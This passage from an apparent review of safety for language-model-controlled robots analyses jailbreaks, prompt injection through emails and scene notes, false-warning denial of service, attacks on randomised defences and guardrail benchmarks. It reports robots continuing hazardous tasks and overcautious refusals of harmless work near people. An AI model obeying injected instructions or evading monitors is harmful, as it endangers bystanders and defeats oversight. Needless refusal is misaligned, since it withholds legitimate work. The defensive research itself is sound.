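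A robot that keeps trying also has more chances to reconsider, but recent models rarely do. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, GPT-6 Astra made 464 decisions over 15 hazardous trials, about 31 per trial. It mentioned the harm in only three of those decisions and continued the task each time. In Sun and colleagues' physical trials, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had begun the task.

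Recovery can also make an accident worse. In one of Alt's simulated laboratory tasks, the robot knocks over a bacterial culture and then has to put away a tube standing in the spill. The safe response is to stop and tell someone. The four models that caused the spill moved the contaminated tube in 39 of 40 episodes.

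## What threat models for embodied agents should assume

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Engineers use it to decide which attacks a robot has to withstand. For a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language, they also have to decide how much protection to expect from execution noise. In the physical trials of jailbroken planners, between 0% and 45% of the harmful acts failed, so no single allowance for noise would suit every robot.

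### Five questions about the attacker

| Question | When noise helps the defender | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give the instruction? | A bystander's speech or sign may arrive garbled | Typed text and emails arrive exactly |
| What is the goal? | A precise act often fails | A failed act may still injure someone or halt the work |
| How many attempts are possible? | The attacker gets one | The attacker can repeat until one works |
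| Does anyone notice failures? | A dropped knife makes someone step in | People blame a clumsy robot |
| Can anyone undo the damage? | The robot fails before the irreversible step | One success does permanent harm |

How an instruction reaches the robot may matter more than how much noise it picks up on the way. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboRisk, 92 simulated tasks for a robot arm controlled by a general-purpose model. In 12 of them, a note, label or tablet screen in the scene carries a planted instruction. GPT-6 Astra ran each of these 12 tasks three times and never obeyed the planted instruction. Sun and Zhang planted their instructions in emails, software updates and the output of the robot's own driver, and these succeeded against the same model in 9 or 10 of 11 tasks. The tasks also differed, since RoboRisk's planted instructions were for openly dangerous acts,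 while some of the emailed ones were only for a change of settings. But the user had asked the agent to deal with the email, which probably gave it more authority than a stray note. An email also arrives without errors and its sender can be anywhere, so a threat model should include attackers who never come near the robot.

Noise protects best against an attacker who wants one precise act, such as a stabbing, and less against one who would accept any injury or breakage. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot from working succeeds whenever a task fails.

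The number of attempts and the chance that someone notices a failure work together. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Someone notices each failure with probability q and ends the attack, and otherwise the attacker tries again without limit. The chance P of eventual success satisfies

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q) · P

because the attacker either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and is back at the start. Solving for P gives

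P = p / (p + q − pq)

| Chance that someone notices a failure | Eventual success if p = 80% | Eventual success if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 98% | 71% |
| 50% | 89% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 22% |

Noise that cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 20% per attempt gives good protection if people notice 90% of failed attempts, but little if they notice only 10%, because the attacker can then usually try again undetected.

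A person also has to suspect an attack rather than an ordinary fault. Automatic monitoring can only partly replace that person. In their survey of robot programs, Li and colleagues cite a test in which 13 vision-language models judged whether a robot had completed its task. The best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

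An attack can cause lasting damage that isn't physical. In one of Sun and Zhang's tasks, an email leads the agent to lower a joint's rotation limit from 320 degrees to 40. The change stays in the configuration file, so it restricts the arm in every later task until someone finds it. Restoring the setting is easy, but execution noise could not have stopped the attack because it required no movement.

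### Can noise count as a defence?

Noise lowers the chance that a precise act succeeds on a single attempt, and many of the failures are visible. It also makes an attack expensive to develop. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that hardware tests of GPT-6 Astra were stopped after unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. An attacker who practises on a real robot faces the same risk of damage.

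Random results also make it harder to tell which of two wordings is better. If one works 40% of the time and the other 60%, an experimenter needs about 97 runs of each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. At four minutes a run, the average in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, that takes 13 hours, not counting time to reset the scene. But an attacker doesn't need that much evidence. Ten runs of each would identify the better wording about 82% of the time, in under an hour and a half. The attacker can also run these tests in private, on a robot of the same model or in a simulator, and use only the winner on the target.

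The other objections are at least as serious. Many harms need little precision, retries help attackers as well as users, and newer robots fail less often. A manufacturer that relies on a 45% failure rate for safety loses that protection when a software update makes the robot more reliable, and no one may think to revise the threat model.

A safety measure should also block harmful acts much more often than harmless ones, and nothing in the physical trials suggests that slips and misjudged positions do this. Measuring these errors helps estimate how often a given attack would work on a given robot today, but the errors shouldn't replace a control meant to prevent the harm.

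### Randomised defences and how they failed

In the late 2010s, several groups tried deliberate noise as a defence for image classifiers. They altered each image at random before classification, for example by cropping and rescaling it. An attacker who had tuned an image to one version of the classifier would then face a slightly different version each time.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains how attackers got around this. To improve an adversarial image, an attacker computes its gradient, the direction in which to change the pixels. With a random alteration t, the gradient from a single draw is unreliable. But

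∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

where f is the classifier's output, x the image and E the average over draws of t. The average of the gradients is therefore the gradient of the average, and the attacker can estimate it from a sample of draws. This is EOT, the method behind the printed turtle, used against a defence instead of a camera.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested three randomized defences, and attacks adapted to them defeated all three. Having a huge number of possible alterations doesn't necessarily help a defence, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), because an adversarial image that fools the model under a moderate number of them often does so under the rest. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says a defence rarely benefits from randomness unless its design gives a principled reason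 for it.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomised defences can be less secure in use than deterministic ones. For example, a hypothetical fixed filter that blocks 80% of attack wordings blocks the same ones every time, so repeating a blocked wording gains nothing. If a random filter instead blocks each attempt independently with a probability of 80%, an attacker who tries any one wording ten times has about an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Both filters would score 80% in a test that tried each wording once.

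The comparison with robots is inexact because people attacking image classifiers could compute gradients and sample thousands of random alterations with almost no effort, while someone attacking a robot has to compare whole wordings over a few slow trials. This cruder method can still work, as it did in the search for altered wording on the SO-100 arm.

### Stopping a robot with a false warning

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a robot may not need a jailbreak. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies short, plausible safety warnings that reach a robot through its microphone. The model responds to these signs of possible danger by stopping, as its designers intended.

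The experiment gave four vision-language models from 2025 pictures of household scenes, each with a task and a transcript of what the robot had heard. For each scene, the model chose one of 25 actions. The experiment covered 15 warnings, some of them commands to stop and others reports of a hazard. It also compared seven system prompts, of which one was a baseline that instructed the model to trust speech and six were defences. The table averages the four models' results for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" also includes needless alerts to people and replies that acknowledge the warning instead of continuing the task.

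| Rule in the system prompt | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust what the microphone picks up | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 31% | 50% |
| Become cautious and ask, but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all speech from the microphone | 12% | 41% |
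| Wait for three consistent warnings in five seconds | 9% | 41% |

On average, the best defences prevented most stops but left much of the disruption, and results varied widely between models. When told to ignore speech, Gemini 3 Flash was disrupted in 5% of trials and Qwen3-VL in 98%, mostly because Qwen kept replying that it would ignore the warning. The attack caused only part of Qwen's disruption, which Steinberg and Gal found was 31.5 percentage points higher than in trials without a warning. Under this prompt, Qwen failed to get on with its task in about two-thirds of trials even without a warning.

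Under the rule to ignore speech, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. The registered-voice rule failed because a model can't recognise a voice from a transcript. The speech system has to check the voice before the text reaches the model.

The attack worked better with two different warnings than with one warning repeated. Without a defence, two different warnings stopped InternVL3.5 in 66% of trials and Qwen in 90%, compared with 36% and 46% for the repeated warning. The gain on Gemini was only 2.5 percentage points. Steinberg and Gal suggest that models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. If so, an unrelated noise that the recogniser misidentifies as an alarm could strengthen a false warning, though nobody has tested this.

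The researchers put the words straight into the transcript, so these trials involved no loudspeaker, microphone or robot. Still, this attack is less sensitive to noise than most, because the warnings are short and use common words, which recognisers transcribe well, and standing still requires no grip or aim. A threat model should assume that anyone within earshot can stop a robot that listens for warnings. Designers may have to accept some of this risk, since a bystander who sees real danger also needs to be able to stop the robot. They can limit the risk by checking claims against other sensors, such as a thermometer in the motor.

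### Checks on the instruction, the plan and each action

A guardrail is a separate safeguard that can block a robot's model. It can check the instruction before planning starts, the plan before the robot moves, or each action just before the robot performs it. Later checks have more information about what will happen but less time to prevent it.

Wang and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark compares six guardrails in the same simulated homes. It uses 300 harmful instructions, reworded using five existing attacks, and 300 harmless ones. The table shows results for the text-only versions with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, but the checking times come from harmless tasks with GPT-4o as the planner.

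| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm under attack | Harmless tasks wrongly stopped | Checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | Instruction | 17.7% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 17.5% | 18.1% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Instruction | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.7 s |
| Llama Guard | Plan | 20.2% | 18.4% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 18.2% | 26.8% | Under 1 s |
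| RoboGuard | Plan | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 31.6% | 3.7% | Almost none |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe allowed the least harm, but by blocking most tasks, harmful or not. With it, the robot caused 36% as much harm as without a guardrail and completed 34% as many harmless tasks, so RoboSafe hardly distinguished between the two. It did slightly better with GPT-4o, where harm fell to 5.8%, but it wrongly stopped 91% of harmless tasks. Llama Guard's check on the instruction offered a far better tradeoff, leaving 42% of the harm and 96% of the harmless work.

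Llama Guard and EMBGuard did worse on average in both columns when they checked the plan instead of the instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that a list of concrete movements may look riskier out of context. But the result depended on the attack. Llama Guard let through 67% of instructions but only 52% of the resulting plans when the attack reworded a harmful request in innocent terms. Against RoboPAIR, it let through 16% of instructions and 42% of plans. Instruction checks and plan checks therefore miss different attacks, which is a reason to use both.

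RoboGuard's reported figures are inconsistent. It intervened in about 7% of attacks with DeepSeek, yet harm fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues credit its ability to make the planner try again, but a guardrail can't prevent harm in more episodes than it intervenes in. Perhaps some of its corrections didn't count as interventions.

Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the camera image as well as the text made them let more attacks through at both stages. Llama Guard's miss rate on instructions rose from 40% to 55%. One explanation is that an everyday kitchen in the picture makes a dangerous request look more ordinary. The images also reduced false stops, so the guardrails may simply have become more lenient.

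Timing matters most for checks on actions. By the time AgentSpec or RoboSafe blocked an action, the planner had finished and the robot had often carried out part of the sequence. Stopping halfway can be dangerous, for example if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

The attackers in this benchmark tuned their wording to the planner or to a substitute for it, but never to the guardrails. The randomised image defences also appeared effective until attackers adapted to them, so these figures probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

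### Reviewing at several points

Zhu and colleagues combined three checks in a system called LEASH. A fast decision model first scores the instruction together with the current camera images. It then scores each proposed action, and any gripper release or pouring during a longer movement. A low score on the instruction ends the task. A low score on either of the later checks makes the planner look for another way. The planner and all three checks follow the same 13 written safety rules.

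| Planner | Harm, without → with LEASH | Tasks handled safely, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.1% → 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.0% → 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.2% → 51.1% |

Each figure comes from 276 simulated runs. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a drink over a laptop, and "handled safely" includes correct refusals.

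This is a large improvement without the heavy loss of useful work seen with RoboSafe, but the checks may not have produced most of it. The planners without LEASH also lacked the safety rules, and no run tested the rules alone. The instruction check blocked only about half of the harmful requests, and Astra refused the rest itself. A planner with the rules and no checks might have done nearly as well.

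RoboRisk also provides little evidence about jailbreaks. Most of its harmful outcomes come from plain requests or dangers in the scene, and Astra resisted all the planted notes without LEASH. The checks receive the same instruction and camera images as the planner, so wording or a sign that misleads one may mislead the other. Liu and colleagues warn about this in their Wuhan University survey and recommend that studies report how independent a monitor is from the planner it supervises.

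Reviewing intentions still left GPT-6 Luna at 12.68%. Luna sometimes ignored the rules, and the action check let 25 of its unsafe actions through. Some of the harm also came from unsteady movement, such as knocking objects over or hitting people. A reviewer can approve a sensible action that the robot then performs badly. The researchers also restarted 299 of Luna's runs with the object already in the gripper after Luna had repeatedly failed to grasp it. Without those restarts, Luna might have completed fewer harmful tasks but dropped more things.

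With LEASH, four planners controlling a physical arm each caused no harm in 13 tasks. That result is compatible with a true harm rate as high as 23% for each planner (95% Wilson interval). Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of 13 tasks with LEASH, down from 10 without it.

The checks added little to the average time per run for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which rose from 245 to 249 seconds. But each check took 1.5 to 2 seconds, a delay that is tolerable only because these planners are so slow. A VLA that chooses new movements several times a second couldn't wait that long. Liu and colleagues suggest running fast geometric checks on every movement, and slower checks on meaning less often or when something looks wrong.

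False stops were worst near people. In simulation, Astra without LEASH safely completed 30 of 36 runs that involved moving a sharp or heavy object around someone's arm or handing over a sharp tool. On the physical robot, with a mannequin's hand on the table, Astra and three other planners declined both tasks without moving. With a phone or a power strip in its place, they started at once. This caution would hinder some attacks, but it would make the robot useless for helping anyone at close range, so manufacturers have a strong reason to reduce it.

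### A test of what survives

No published trial isolates the effect of noise on an attack, but most of what such a trial needs already exists. A good trial would use the same wording and the same model in text, in simulation and on hardware, and pair each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same movements. It would then vary the noise deliberately.

The first runs should have as little noise as possible, with sampling off and the objects in fixed positions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this order for randomised defences, because an attack that fails even with the randomness fixed probably has a fault of its own. The experimenters would then add one source of noise at a time, in steps, for instance by moving the objects 1 cm and then 3 cm, or by playing background speech at two volumes. Let H(n) be the share of harmful tasks the robot completes at noise level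 n, and B(n) the share of matched harmless tasks. Then

R(n) = [ H(n) / H(0) ] ÷ [ B(n) / B(0) ]

measures how well the attack survives compared with ordinary work, with level 0 as the lowest the equipment allows. Suppose noise cuts harmful completions from 60% to 30% and harmless ones from 90% to 60%. The attack keeps half of its success and the harmless tasks keep two-thirds of theirs, so R is 0.75, and the noise weakens the attack more than it weakens ordinary work.

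R leaves out unintended harm, so the test should also count every injury or breakage in both the harmful and harmless sets of runs. If the gap between the two counts widens as noise increases, noise is amplifying the attack. Each run should record whether the model accepted the request, whether the plan could work, whether the robot reached the goal, what else it damaged and whether an observer noticed. A second round should let the attacker tune the wording under the same noise, a step that tests of early randomised defences mistakenly left out.

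The proposed test would take 960 physical trials, with 160 harmful and 160 harmless runs at each of three noise levels. That is a lot, but Sun and colleagues ran 864 for their study of refusal, which is the closest existing design. The Wuhan survey also proposes a three-level protocol that overlaps with this test.

| Feature | Proposed test | Liu and colleagues' protocol | Sun and colleagues' study |
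|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes | Not a separate level | Yes |
| Simulation | Yes | Level 1 | Yes |
| Real sensors, before full robot trials | Worth adding | Level 2 | No |
| Robot acting in a closed loop | Yes | Level 3 | Yes |
| Harmless comparison | Same movements as the harmful task | Ordinary tasks the robot can do | None |
| Noise | Raised in set steps | Realistic conditions | Whatever the setup produced |
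| Attacker adapts to the noise | Second round | Not specified | One wording per task |

Level 2 of the Wuhan protocol fills a gap in the proposed test by playing an instruction to a real microphone or showing a sign to a real camera. This would measure what is lost during input without the expense of moving a robot. Liu and colleagues also ask for results at every stage and for measures the proposed test lacks, such as whether an attack persists in the robot's memory. Their protocol doesn't require harmless tasks with matching movements or noise added in controlled steps. Without those, a drop in success between simulation and hardware could come from the attack, the robot or a difference between the two scenes.

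Hardware tests have to measure the planner's refusals again, as well as the robot's movement. The planners that declined to work near a mannequin's hand would have appeared far more compliant in a study that used only simulation.

For dangerous trials, Liu and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speeds, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. The damaged hardware in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* suggests that these precautions are necessary even when nobody is attacking. They also change what the test measures, because a slow arm with a silicone knife drops things less violently than a fast one with a steel blade. Experimenters should therefore record what slipped, where it landed and how fast it was moving, so that others can judge what the same failure would do outside the cage.
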